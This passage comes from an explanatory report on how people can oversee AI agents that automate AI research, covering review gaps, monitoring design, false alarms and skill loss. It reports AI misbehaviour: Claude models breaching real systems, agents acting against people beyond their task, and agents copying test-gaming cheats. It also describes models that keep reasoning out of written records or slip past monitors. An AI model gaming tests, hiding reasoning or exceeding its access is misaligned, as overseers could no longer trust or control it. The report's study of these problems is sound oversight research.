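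The shortcut may do no harm at first, but later agents may copy it because they tend to follow patterns in existing code. The company might then add a privacy check to the dedicated part of the code, believing that every request passes through that part. Requests that take the shortcut would skip the check, and the diff that adds the check wouldn't show those requests.

Casserini and colleagues make a conceptual argument and did not test how often this happens. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) provides some evidence. It examined pairs of successive changes by agents in which the first change made a function handle inputs or errors differently from what was intended, and the second failed its tests. An AI judge found that the second change left the earlier fault as it was in 86% of cases and rewrote the function in 7%. Faults therefore tended to persist, but the judge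 linked them to the failed test in only 21% of cases.

The same thing could happen to the tests AI researchers rely on. Suppose agents maintain a 1,000-question test of whether a model is safe. In each of ten updates, they remove 2% of the remaining questions because they are duplicated, badly worded or out of date. A reviewer might reasonably approve every update, but by the end 183 questions are gone. If these include many of the hardest ones, the next model will score better without being any safer. Someone has to compare the current test with the original to notice this.

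### Was review ever complete?

One reply to these concerns is that human review was always partial. In the open-source data from early 2024, more than a fifth of merged changes had no formal review by a second person, even excluding the high-volume accounts. Review also missed serious errors. Anthropic's engineers missed the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website, and the company found that an automated Claude reviewer would have caught about a third of them before they reached users.

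Agents may also free people to concentrate on the most important parts of review. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 71% of respondents said their reviews had shifted towards larger questions, such as a change's design and purpose, while 14% disagreed. Among those asked about using AI for review, 78% thought it had improved their reviews and 4% thought it had made them worse. These are opinions from one company, and fewer than one in ten of the developers invited took part, but the results are hard to reconcile with the view that AI has simply made review worse.

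The reply is less convincing about what happens to a change that nobody reviews. When people wrote the code, the author usually understood it and could answer questions when something broke. If an agent wrote the code and the developer only glanced at it, there may be nobody to ask. Review also used to spread knowledge through a team. Of the developers surveyed, 62% said that review now felt less like an opportunity for mentoring. They were divided on whether it had become less useful for keeping up their own understanding of the code, with 43% agreeing and 38% disagreeing.

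Whether agents free enough time for engineers to review all the code depends on how much the company wants to produce. The median respondent in the same survey spent six to ten hours a week on review. At ten hours each, 40 engineers would do as much review as the ten full-time reviewers in the earlier example. If agents took over the rest of their work, all 40 could review full time and read 40,000 lines a day. That is 63% of the 64,000 lines, compared with 16% with ten full-time reviewers. If the company also limited its agents to 32,000 lines a day, the reviewers would be back at 80% of capacity. They could then read every line, and the company would still produce four times as much code as it did before.

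A company could increase its output several times over and still review everything if it spent the time it saved on review. Chan and colleagues point out that it might instead use that time to make its models more capable, which would increase the need for oversight, or it might employ fewer researchers, which would leave fewer people to provide oversight. Also, few engineers may be able to review carefully for forty hours a week. Even at the present six to ten hours a week, 56% of the developers surveyed found review more mentally draining than before AI-assisted coding, while 24% disagreed.

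## What monitoring automated research requires

People can monitor agents' work without reading all of it. Software follows the work and alerts a person when something looks wrong, so the person is on the loop and reads only what the software flags. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, calls the property that makes this possible "monitorability". Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Effective monitoring should reveal mistakes, unauthorised actions and unapproved strategies, then trigger an automatic safeguard or a human review.

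### The parts of a monitoring system

A monitoring system needs at least five parts:

1. A record of what the agent did, the reasoning it wrote down, the data it used and the version of the code it ran.
2. A standard for what the work should look like.
3. A detector that compares the record with the standard.
4. A rule for when to alert someone, and whom.
5. A person who understands the alert and has the authority to act on it.

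Suppose an agent is trying to make a small model better at mathematics. The engineers have set aside 1,000 questions as a test, and the model answers 600 of them correctly. The agent gathers new training data from the web, retrains the model and reports that the model now answers 705 correctly. But one of the websites had published 300 of the test questions with their answers. The model gets 285 of these right because it has seen the answers. It gets 420 of the other 700 right, which is 60%, the same rate as before. The model is no better at mathematics, and the whole gain of 10.5 percentage points comes from test data that leaked into training.

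The record has to connect the score to the exact data and code that produced it. If the agent saved only the score and the finished model, an engineer who became suspicious a month later couldn't search the training data for test questions. Downloading the pages again might not help, since the website may have changed. The agent's written reasoning is also worth keeping. It might mention that one site had questions very like those in the test, which would show the engineer where to look.

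Without a standard, the software can confirm only that the program ran and added up the score correctly, and the program did both. The software can catch test questions in the training data only if someone has written down a rule against them. The owner of the separate Search Console accounts, described earlier, never wrote down the rule that mattered, so no check could enforce it. A standard can also include expected results. If similar changes have usually gained a point or two, a gain of 10.5 points deserves a closer look even if it breaks no rule.

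The simplest detector searches the training data for each test question. Suppose 240 of the 300 leaked questions are word-for-word copies, which the search finds, and 60 are reworded, which it misses. If the engineers delete the copies and train again, the model will get about 57 of the 60 reworded questions right, plus 60% of the other 940, for a total of 621. The false gain shrinks to about two points, which makes it more believable. Without a detector, the record and the rule still exist, but nobody compares them unless they already suspect a leak.

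The alert rule has to allow for harmless matches, because any large dataset will contain a few simple questions that also appear in the test. Alerting someone to every match will produce a lot of useless alerts, but waiting until half the test has leaked will miss this case. The rule also has to specify how quickly the alert goes out, because other agents may have run forty experiments on the same data by the time the overlap appears in a weekly summary.

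Finally, the person who gets the alert has to know that a 24% overlap makes the score worthless, and has to have the authority to stop the experiments. An engineer whose job is to restart failed programs may see that this one finished normally and close the alert. A researcher who understands the problem but needs a manager's approval to stop another team's work may have to let the experiments run all weekend.

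### During the work or afterwards

In 2026 Anthropic had records of a serious problem but at first searched only some of them. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems during four cybersecurity tests built by an outside partner. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet.

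Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did, from tests in which the company believed Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents and disclosed them on 30 July. The scan had missed another set of transcripts from tests with internet access, which staff came across in August while collecting material for METR. One of these recorded a fourth incident, which had happened in January, about seven months earlier.

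This kind of monitoring can help people understand an incident and prevent later ones, but it can't stop the first. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic lists "asynchronous" monitoring, which examines records after the agent has acted, separately from "blocking interventions" such as pull request reviews and restrictions on what an agent can reach. Under the definitions used here, someone who reads the results of a nightly scan is out of the loop for any task an agent can finish before the scan runs.

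AISI moved towards faster monitoring after an incident of its own. In August 2026 it reported that agents with internet access had taken sustained action against real people, beyond what their task allowed. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests, restricted internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered how it designed them. It resumed most testing around the start of October.

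Automated research needs slower monitoring as well as fast monitoring. *Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 report for AISI by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, based partly on 25 expert interviews, divides oversight of AI systems into auditing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. In the leaked-data example, a live monitor might stop the experiment, but the team would still need the full record to find out which earlier results used the same website.

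### Measuring oversight across a company

A company also needs to know whether its oversight as a whole is keeping up with its agents. Chan and colleagues propose fourteen metrics for the automation of AI research, five of which are directly relevant to this.

| Metric | What the company would record | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Permission lists | Which actions AI systems may take, and how much human approval each action needs | Covers what agents may do, which can differ from what they do |
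| AI use in high-stakes decisions | Whether AI supplied the options, the analysis or the recommendation when people decided on a large training run or a release | Staff may understate AI's part; the metric doesn't show whether the decision was good |
| Researchers' time allocation | How much time people spend writing code, directing agents and reviewing their output | Time spent doesn't measure attention; tracking raises privacy concerns |
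| Defects by level of oversight | How many AI-produced outputs have defects, grouped by how closely people reviewed them, and when the defects came to light | Counts only the defects that someone finds |
| Subversion incidents | Real cases in which an AI system tried to undermine research, for example by sabotaging an experiment or hiding misbehaviour | Successful concealment leaves nothing to count; people may disagree about what qualifies |

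Permission lists give the earliest warning that the demand for oversight is rising. If a company lets agents start large training runs without approval, that demand rises before any run has gone wrong. The lists would also show gradual changes that people might otherwise miss. In January, agents might be allowed only to suggest deleting old datasets. By June they might be allowed to delete them with approval, and by September without it.

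Time allocation and the use of AI in decisions change as people hand work over, so tracking them can also give warning before errors appear. But the results need careful interpretation. Suppose researchers go from spending 10% of their time on review to 25%, which looks reassuring. If their agents' output has grown eightfold in the meantime, review time per line has fallen by more than two thirds. The survey on decisions would ask what AI contributed and how people oversaw it. A company could attach the survey to the approval form for a training run, so that people answer while they still remember the decision.

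Defects and subversion incidents are counted late, because something has to go wrong and somebody has to discover it. Chan and colleagues note that errors in scientific papers may surface only long after publication. A falling count is also ambiguous, like the falling intervention rate described earlier, but a company can re-examine a random sample of outputs. If experts closely check 200 unreviewed outputs in spring and another 200 in autumn, and find ten defects the first time and eighteen the second, the unreviewed work has probably become worse or harder, and more of it needs review.

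The early metrics are also easier to collect. Chan and colleagues consider permission lists, time allocation and the survey of high-stakes decisions the most feasible starting points for tracking oversight. Recording incidents takes somewhat more effort, and tracing defects takes the most, partly because people and agents often write different parts of the same output. Outsiders may see little of this data. Chan and colleagues expect companies to consider the data on high-stakes decisions highly sensitive because it reveals strategy, and suggest that governments could collect it confidentially.

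Monitoring automated research requires more than one metric. More AI involvement in important decisions could be harmless if the systems are reliable, but it is a serious concern if defects are also rising.

### Letting AI do the reviewing

AI systems have some advantages as overseers, and AI agents are in some ways easier to oversee than people. Chan and colleagues point out that agents' work is easier to audit because they produce extensive logs, written reasoning and internal data. If a researcher tries six analyses and reports one, there may be no record of the other five, but an agent's log can include them all. Companies can also monitor agents continuously, which would be impractical and socially unacceptable with human employees.

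Anthropic already uses AI this way for code. An automated Claude reviewer checks every proposed change for bugs, security flaws and other defects before it joins the shared code. The earlier figure, that such a reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past claude.ai incidents, comes from running it on old changes. Anthropic's engineers had missed all of those bugs, so catching a third would have improved on the company's review process at the time.

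The result supports adding an AI reviewer more than it supports removing the human one. About two-thirds of the bugs would still have got through. The test covered only bugs that people had missed, so it can't show how many of the bugs people catch would get past the AI. It also doesn't measure false alarms, so a useless reviewer that objected to every change would have got a perfect score.

Code review mostly checks whether a program does what its author intended. It is harder to judge whether the research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can make this judgment by asking them to choose between two AI safety research proposals in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. With only 92 pairs, random guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%, so the best model's result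 is barely distinguishable from chance. Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026 with three newer models, and two scored near chance and one below it.

The labels are experts' opinions, and a model that disagrees with them could occasionally be right. But newer models are much better than their predecessors at many other tasks, and that improvement hasn't carried over to this one. AI systems seem to do better when an experiment can settle the question. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score higher on benchmarks, in some cases better than human experts did.

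An AI reviewer could therefore be a good choice for finding leaked test questions, since the rule is clear and the evidence is in the files. There is much less reason to rely on one to decide whether the test measures anything worth improving.

### False alarms

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms when serious faults are rare. Let *p* be the share of experiments with a serious fault, *d* the share of faulty experiments that the detector flags, and *f* the share of sound experiments that it flags by mistake. Then

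share of alerts that are real = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Suppose agents run 10,000 experiments a week, ten of which have a serious fault, and a detector flags nine of those ten along with 2% of the sound experiments. It would raise about 200 false alarms a week, so only about one alert in 23 would be real. If each alert takes half an hour to check, checking them all would take more than 100 hours a week.

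The engineers could make the detector less sensitive. If it then flagged 0.2% of sound experiments and six of the ten faulty ones, it would raise about 26 alerts a week, and almost a quarter would be real. But four faulty experiments would go undetected instead of one. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a missed fault would do. It may be acceptable for experiments on toy models but not for the data that will train the company's next model.

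Another option is to have an AI system check the alerts before a person sees them. After finding the fourth cybersecurity incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%), which Claude then reviewed. At one transcript a minute, a person would have needed about 77 working years to review them.

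The search found the four known incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. Finding the known ones is a useful test of the method, but four is a small sample. A search that caught only 70% of such incidents would still find all four about a quarter of the time (0.7^4 ≈ 0.24). The conclusion that there were no others also depends on how well Claude can judge the behaviour of Claude models.

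### Shared blind spots

A second reviewer helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose each of two reviewers misses 20% of faults. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 4% of faults will get past both. But if the second reviewer is a copy of the first, it may miss 80% of the faults the first one missed, so doubling the reviewing would only reduce missed faults from 20% to 16%. The same problem arises between an agent and its reviewer if both accept the same wrong assumption. In the *DiscoveryAgent* test described earlier, all three AI auditors missed the same dropped warning.

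A model doesn't always miss cheating by other copies of itself. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), an OpenAI model reviewed code written by other copies of the same model. Some of the code cheated by producing the answer that a faulty test expected. The reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats. These cheats were relatively easy to catch because they were visible in the code and broke an explicit rule. A leak of reworded test questions would not be visible in the code.

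### Cheating that spreads after a reviewer rejects it

The AI reviewer in that experiment reached the right verdict almost every time, but this didn't stop other agents from cheating. Each of the 172 cheats went into a record that another agent could read, nearly always with the label "rejected". Of the agents that saw one, 59 (34%) also cheated.

The experiment was one of seventeen that Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School ran with about 20,000 agents. The agents received programming problems in which one test had a wrong expected answer, so correct code would fail it. Their instructions were not to write code for particular test inputs and to report any task they couldn't complete as specified. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail the test, or report the fault.

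When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In most of the team experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' work, where software marked code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Vaid suggests that agents may take an accepted cheat as permission, or may simply learn from it a method that works. The evidence supports both explanations. When agents were also told that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, copying fell from 96% to 68%, so the cheat's acceptance had mattered. But most agents still copied the cheat, which showed them how to pass a faulty test that honest code always failed.

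Warnings worked best before the system had accepted a cheat. When an honest agent posted a warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label and 82% if it was marked as accepted. Warnings also reduced cheating in larger networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater and no labels. Over three rounds, cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% when the honest agents stayed silent, but it was 12% at the end when they posted warnings.

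The monitoring system described above must therefore also keep other agents from reading and reusing the bad results it rejects. Vaid recommends that a system mark work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and that warnings reach the team before then. Removing rejected cheats from the shared record might also help, but Vaid has not tested this. Starting with a fresh agent seems to help as well. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation, 70% cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

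The exact rates may not apply elsewhere. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and about four-fifths of the agents ran on a single model. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. However, another study that Vaid cites found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. The comparisons within the experiments are more reliable than the rates, because Vaid showed agents the same cheat and changed only what they were told about it.

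### Records that reveal less

All of these methods depend on a record that shows what the agent was doing. On 2 December 2026, AISI published evidence that such records are becoming less informative. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that companies typically have one advanced AI agent monitor another by reading its actions and its written reasoning about what to do. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

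One of these properties is that models need to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. AISI tested how hard a mathematics problem models could solve without writing any steps. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models AISI had tested before was about six minutes. If a model can solve such problems without writing anything down, a monitor may have no text to read for the step where the reasoning went wrong.

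Recent models are also better at keeping specified content out of their written reasoning when researchers ask them to, though this is hard to sustain over tens of thousands of words. 凤凰网 notes that AISI gave no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use. In a separate simulation, recent models more often got past a monitor that checked only their actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse on its own.

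Testing a monitor is harder if models behave differently when they think someone is watching. In 96% of cases in one of AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, though this doesn't mean that it changed its behaviour.

The computer that runs the experiment can log which files a program opened and which version of the data it used, regardless of what the agent chooses to write. In the leaked-data example, these logs would be enough to find the overlap even if the agent had written nothing about the website. They would be less helpful for learning why the agent chose that website or whether it knew about the leak.

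### Who checks the monitor?

A monitor can fail without anyone noticing, because a broken detector and a week without problems both produce no alerts. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary on the company's report, describes a gap in how Anthropic's classifiers, the automatic filters that look for dangerous requests, covered chemical and biological risks. Anthropic did not notice the gap for eleven months. These classifiers were meant to prevent misuse by customers, but a monitor of research agents could fail in the same way.

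monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, write that AI monitors, which companies often build from their own models, are now the main form of oversight for agents inside AI companies. They propose that independent evaluators work inside a company and test its claims about its monitors. Among these claims are that the monitors cover every internal use of agents, that they would detect an agent operating without authorisation, and that people have good reason to trust the monitors themselves. Each can be false when the others are true. An excellent monitor is no help with agents that it isn't connected to. The safety lab Apollo Research has announced a first pilot of this approach with OpenAI.

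Chan and colleagues suggest a more direct test, in which researchers instruct an AI system to sabotage work in a closed copy of the company's research environment and count how often the monitors catch it. This measures whether the monitors can detect sabotage, but not how often agents would attempt it without instructions. A closed copy may also differ from the real environment in ways that affect the result.

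An outside evaluator can also review a company's written argument that the risk from its models is low. In August 2026, Anthropic claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models, or behaviour that people did not intend, was low as of July. In METR's October assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the claim as a best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence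 suggested.

METR's review was fairly brief and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report, so METR did not test the monitors. Anthropic could veto publication or remove passages, but it removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to the company's comments.

Jurkovic and colleagues were reassured mostly by what the models could not yet do, and that reassurance will weaken as models improve. A company would then have to rely more on monitoring, which AISI's findings suggest is getting harder.

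METR had much more access for a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Such a threshold is a company-wide alert rule, and it gives people extra time only if they can tell when models have crossed it.

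## How supervising automation affects attention and skill

An alert about a faulty experiment is useful only if the person who receives it can work out what went wrong. Supervising automation makes that harder in two ways. Within a single session, people who watch a system that is usually right stop paying close attention and lose track of what it is doing. Over months or years, their skills fade without practice, and newcomers who have never done the work by hand may not acquire them.

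Suppose an agent has been tuning a model all day, and an engineer learns that the model's error rate has suddenly jumped. If the engineer has tuned hundreds of models but spent the day in meetings, an hour with the log may be enough to catch up. If they last tuned a model two years ago, they may read the whole log without remembering which settings tend to cause such a jump. An engineer who joined after agents took over the tuning never learned which settings those are. The log records what happened, but interpreting it takes skill that comes from practice.

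### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) discusses both processes in industrial plants that a computer runs until abnormal conditions require a human operator to take over.

Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest. The operator also has to check that the automatic system is working and take over if it isn't. Taking over requires skill, which fades without use. When experienced operators move a process to a new level, they make few adjustments and the process settles smoothly, while beginners overshoot the target and then overcorrect. After a long period of only watching, an experienced operator may perform like a beginner. They may also be unable to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from misjudging their last adjustment. People usually take over when something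 has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual.

Knowledge fades in the same way. People most easily recall what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the results. Bainbridge reports a concern that automated plants of the time were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations of operators could not be expected to have.

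An operator also needs to know the current state of the plant. Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to step in suddenly must decide with very little information.

Experiments going back to 1950 had found that even highly motivated people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happens. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a written log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. The problem is deeper if the company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than a person. The operator then has what Bainbridge calls "an impossible task", because they can't check those decisions as they happen and can only judge whether they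 seem acceptable.

Operators therefore get less practice as automation improves, while the cases left to them become rarer and harder. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

Bainbridge argues mostly from experience in plants and cockpits, with a few supporting studies. Part of the argument applies less strongly to AI research, because a company can usually pause an experiment while an engineer reads the log, whereas a pilot can't stop an aircraft to study the instruments. Bainbridge treats shutting down as the straightforward answer wherever it is simple and cheap. A pause gives people time to work out what has happened, but it doesn't restore a skill they have lost.

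### Losing track during a session

Human-factors researchers use the term "situation awareness" for knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested how automation affects it. They automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that makes decisions using rules from human experts, and varied how much control people kept. Then the expert system failed and people had to make the decisions themselves.

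Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the automation failed. How much awareness people lost depended largely on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris think the most likely cause was a shift from working things out to passively receiving information. This would explain why a detailed log is not enough to keep an engineer informed. An engineer who reads about the agent's choice of the next experiment can move on without asking why the last one failed, which they would have to ask if they were making the choice themselves.

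Later research found a trade-off, which the National Academies call the "lumberjack effect" after the idea that taller trees fall harder. More automation improves the combined performance of people and machines when everything works, but may worsen it when something fails. Letting people keep some decisions improves their awareness, though generally not enough to solve the problem. People are furthest out of the loop when a system performs a whole function, from gathering information to acting on it, as research agents increasingly do.

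According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), people become complacent about automation when several tasks compete for their attention. An engineer who directs ten agents is always in this position. Calling such complacency laziness would be unfair, since companies usually automate a task so that people can do something else.

### Following wrong advice

Automation bias can make people miss a problem because the system didn't alert them to it, or follow the system's advice despite contradictory evidence. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes an experiment with 80 students that measured both errors. The students took eight short simulated flights, using a joystick to follow a moving target while watching gauges and a map. They had to press the right button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half of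 them had an automated aid that announced these events and gave instructions for responding. The researchers warned them that the aid could be wrong but said the gauges and map were always right.

The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, while students without it missed an average of 0.18. On six other events, the aid gave advice that the gauges or map contradicted, and students followed that advice an average of 3.92 times.

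Even so, students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 events compared with 84 for those without it. The aid helped with ordinary events but made errors much more common on the few where it failed. Whether the aid is worth using depends on how much harm each error does. At a company that relies on an AI monitor, people's average score could improve even as they miss more of the rare faults that the monitor misses.

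The students followed the aid even though they believed it made mistakes. They estimated it was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. A notice that an AI system can make mistakes may therefore do little to make people check its output.

These were students with little at stake, but professionals make such errors too. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reports two experiments with simulated flight tasks, one with students and one with commercial pilots. In both, people who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors.

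Companies may not get more careful checking by holding reviewers responsible for what they approve. In a related paper on pilots, Mosier and colleagues report that trying to make pilots accountable had no significant effect on performance. Performance differed only when the researchers later compared pilots by how accountable they said they felt. Careful pilots may both feel more responsible and check more, in which case giving a careless reviewer formal responsibility would change little.

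Recent medical studies show that doctors can err by following an AI model's bad advice or by passing over its good advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, describes a trial in which a model's wrong advice misled doctors even though they had training in AI literacy. In another trial, doctors diagnosed written cases with or without GPT-4. Those with it scored 76% and those without it 74%, while the model alone scored 92%, so the doctors who had GPT-4 must have passed over a lot of good advice. To improve on an AI system's work, a reviewer must tell its good advice from its bad, which takes knowledge of the subject.

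### Learning less from work that AI does

People often gain that knowledge by doing the work. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether programmers still gain it when AI helps. They recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. Each had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the full solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on the library's concepts, reading code and finding errors.

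The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15% of the marks (the paper gives 17%), a difference of 0.74 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a typical programmer without AI scored higher than about 77% of those with it. The AI group was not significantly faster, but everyone in it finished both tasks, while four of the 26 programmers without AI ran out of time.

The largest gap was on questions about finding errors. Programmers without AI ran into a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the AI group. Shen and Tamkin think fixing those errors taught the programmers without AI how the library works. This matters for oversight because much of a reviewer's job is finding errors.

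The experiment measured learning, not the loss of skills people already had. Tom Smykowski, a critic quoted by InfoQ (2026), says the study shows only how AI affects people learning something new. But experienced researchers also have to learn new things, especially in a field where agents keep producing unfamiliar methods and code. More than half of the participants had at least seven years' coding experience, and the group without AI scored higher on average at every level of experience.

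Other reasons for caution are that the experiment lasted about an hour and that the participants didn't need the library for their jobs. If they had needed it, they might have learned it later. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning more than a chat assistant does, because agents need even less human participation, but they did not test this.

Evidence from everyday use is harder to interpret. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that students scored much higher on assignments where they could use AI than in supervised exams without it. Assignments and exams also differ in format, timing and stakes, so AI may not explain the gap. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) finds that newer cohorts practise differently from older ones in a way consistent with AI use, but its tests do not show that AI caused the change.

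### Losing skills people already have

To measure loss of skill, researchers have to test people without AI before and after a period of using it. The best-known recent example is a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* of doctors who perform colonoscopies, camera inspections of the bowel in which AI software can mark possible growths on the screen. The study covered 19 doctors and 1,443 examinations done without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations before AI came into routine use and in 22.4% afterwards, a drop of about a fifth.

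Sánchez treats this as a signal that needs further testing, because a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other changes, and the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. The loss would matter mainly when the software is unavailable or wrong. In a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, doctors using AI found adenomas in 54.8% of patients, compared with 40.4% for doctors without it.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, June 2026) found no such loss. The trial followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI, and measured how often they found a growth of at least five millimetres. The six experienced doctors did so in 28.3% of examinations before using AI and 27.2% after they stopped using it, a difference well within chance. The seven less experienced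 doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had AI. Their rate afterwards was 36.3%, but after adjustment for differences between the doctors, this was hardly better than their starting rate, so they had learned nothing lasting from the software.

This trial isn't conclusive either. The experienced doctors performed only about 180 examinations each with AI, which may be too few for a skill to fade. The results are also statistically consistent with a fall to roughly 23%, almost as large as the one in the Lancet study.

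Neither result transfers directly to expert researchers. A doctor using this software still steers the camera and looks at every image, and so keeps practising most of the skill. A researcher who delegates an experiment to an agent may practise almost none of the skills involved and could lose more. Deciding whether an experiment makes sense is also a different ability from spotting a growth on a screen, and may fade more slowly or more quickly. Aviation is a closer comparison for this kind of judgement. Inside Science's *How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots' Performance* (2014) reports a study suggesting that pilots who rely too much on automation can lose the critical thinking they need to adapt to unexpected situations.

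### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, combine these findings into a broader argument. They hold that today's AI agents weaken the human oversight they depend on, or in their words, "oversight degrades the overseer". The argument has four premises:

1. Using agents safely requires people who understand and judge what the agents do while they are doing it.
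2. The design of current agent systems makes this very hard.
3. Continued use of AI weakens the abilities that oversight requires.
4. Poor oversight can then affect training, and produce agents that are even harder to oversee.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that live oversight is needed because nobody can test in advance everything an agent might do, and because people who review only the output miss errors. This is convincing when a bad step, such as deleting data or publishing private records, does harm that nobody can undo. It is less convincing when the result can be checked completely. For example, a mathematician who has read a theorem's formal statement doesn't need to watch an agent search for the proof.

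The claim that current systems make oversight hard has the best support. Users have to pursue their own goals while guarding against the agent's mistakes. Agents produce more text than users can follow and keep asking for permission, until people approve requests without reading them closely. Mitchell and colleagues call this "approval fatigue". The experiments on attention give good reason to expect it, and most developers surveyed by Newman and colleagues said review had become more draining. But some of the strain comes from how much work a company assigns, and a better interface would not remove it.

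The evidence that using AI reduces people's abilities over time is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues cite, among others, a 2025 study by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues that measured electrical activity in the brain during essay writing. People who wrote with a language model had significantly lower connectivity between brain regions. But connectivity doesn't measure skill, and a person who hands over part of the writing has less to do, so one would expect some difference even if they could write just as well alone. Essay writing is also very different from supervising research. The studies of doctors test for lost skill more directly, but their results conflict.

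The slogan also conflates overseeing work with handing it over. The programmers who learned least in Shen and Tamkin's experiment had let AI write or fix their code and had hardly overseen it. A person who checks an agent's work by questioning it and trying to break it may learn a great deal. The evidence supports the claim that people learn less when they stop doing a task and passively accept the result. Much of today's oversight is passive in this way, but it doesn't have to be.

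The last premise concerns training, which often relies on human approval. If tired users approve whatever looks fluent, training could reward confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to approve. Mitchell and colleagues call this a potential feedback loop and cite evidence that users prefer models that flatter them. That evidence makes the mechanism plausible, but nobody has shown that approvals by tired overseers have made agents harder to oversee. Mitchell and colleagues also note that developers increasingly train models on feedback from other AI systems. They see this as a further loss of human correction, but it should also reduce the damage from careless human approvals.

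Their paper goes on to propose design changes and working practices that would help people stay alert and keep their skills.

### Which skills still matter

One reply is that programmers have given up detailed work before without losing control. Early programmers wrote instructions for a particular processor. Most programmers now write in languages such as Python and never look at the instructions the processor receives, and few people consider this a dangerous loss of skill. Shen and Tamkin accept part of this argument. They left code-writing questions out of their quiz partly because details such as syntax are easy to look up.

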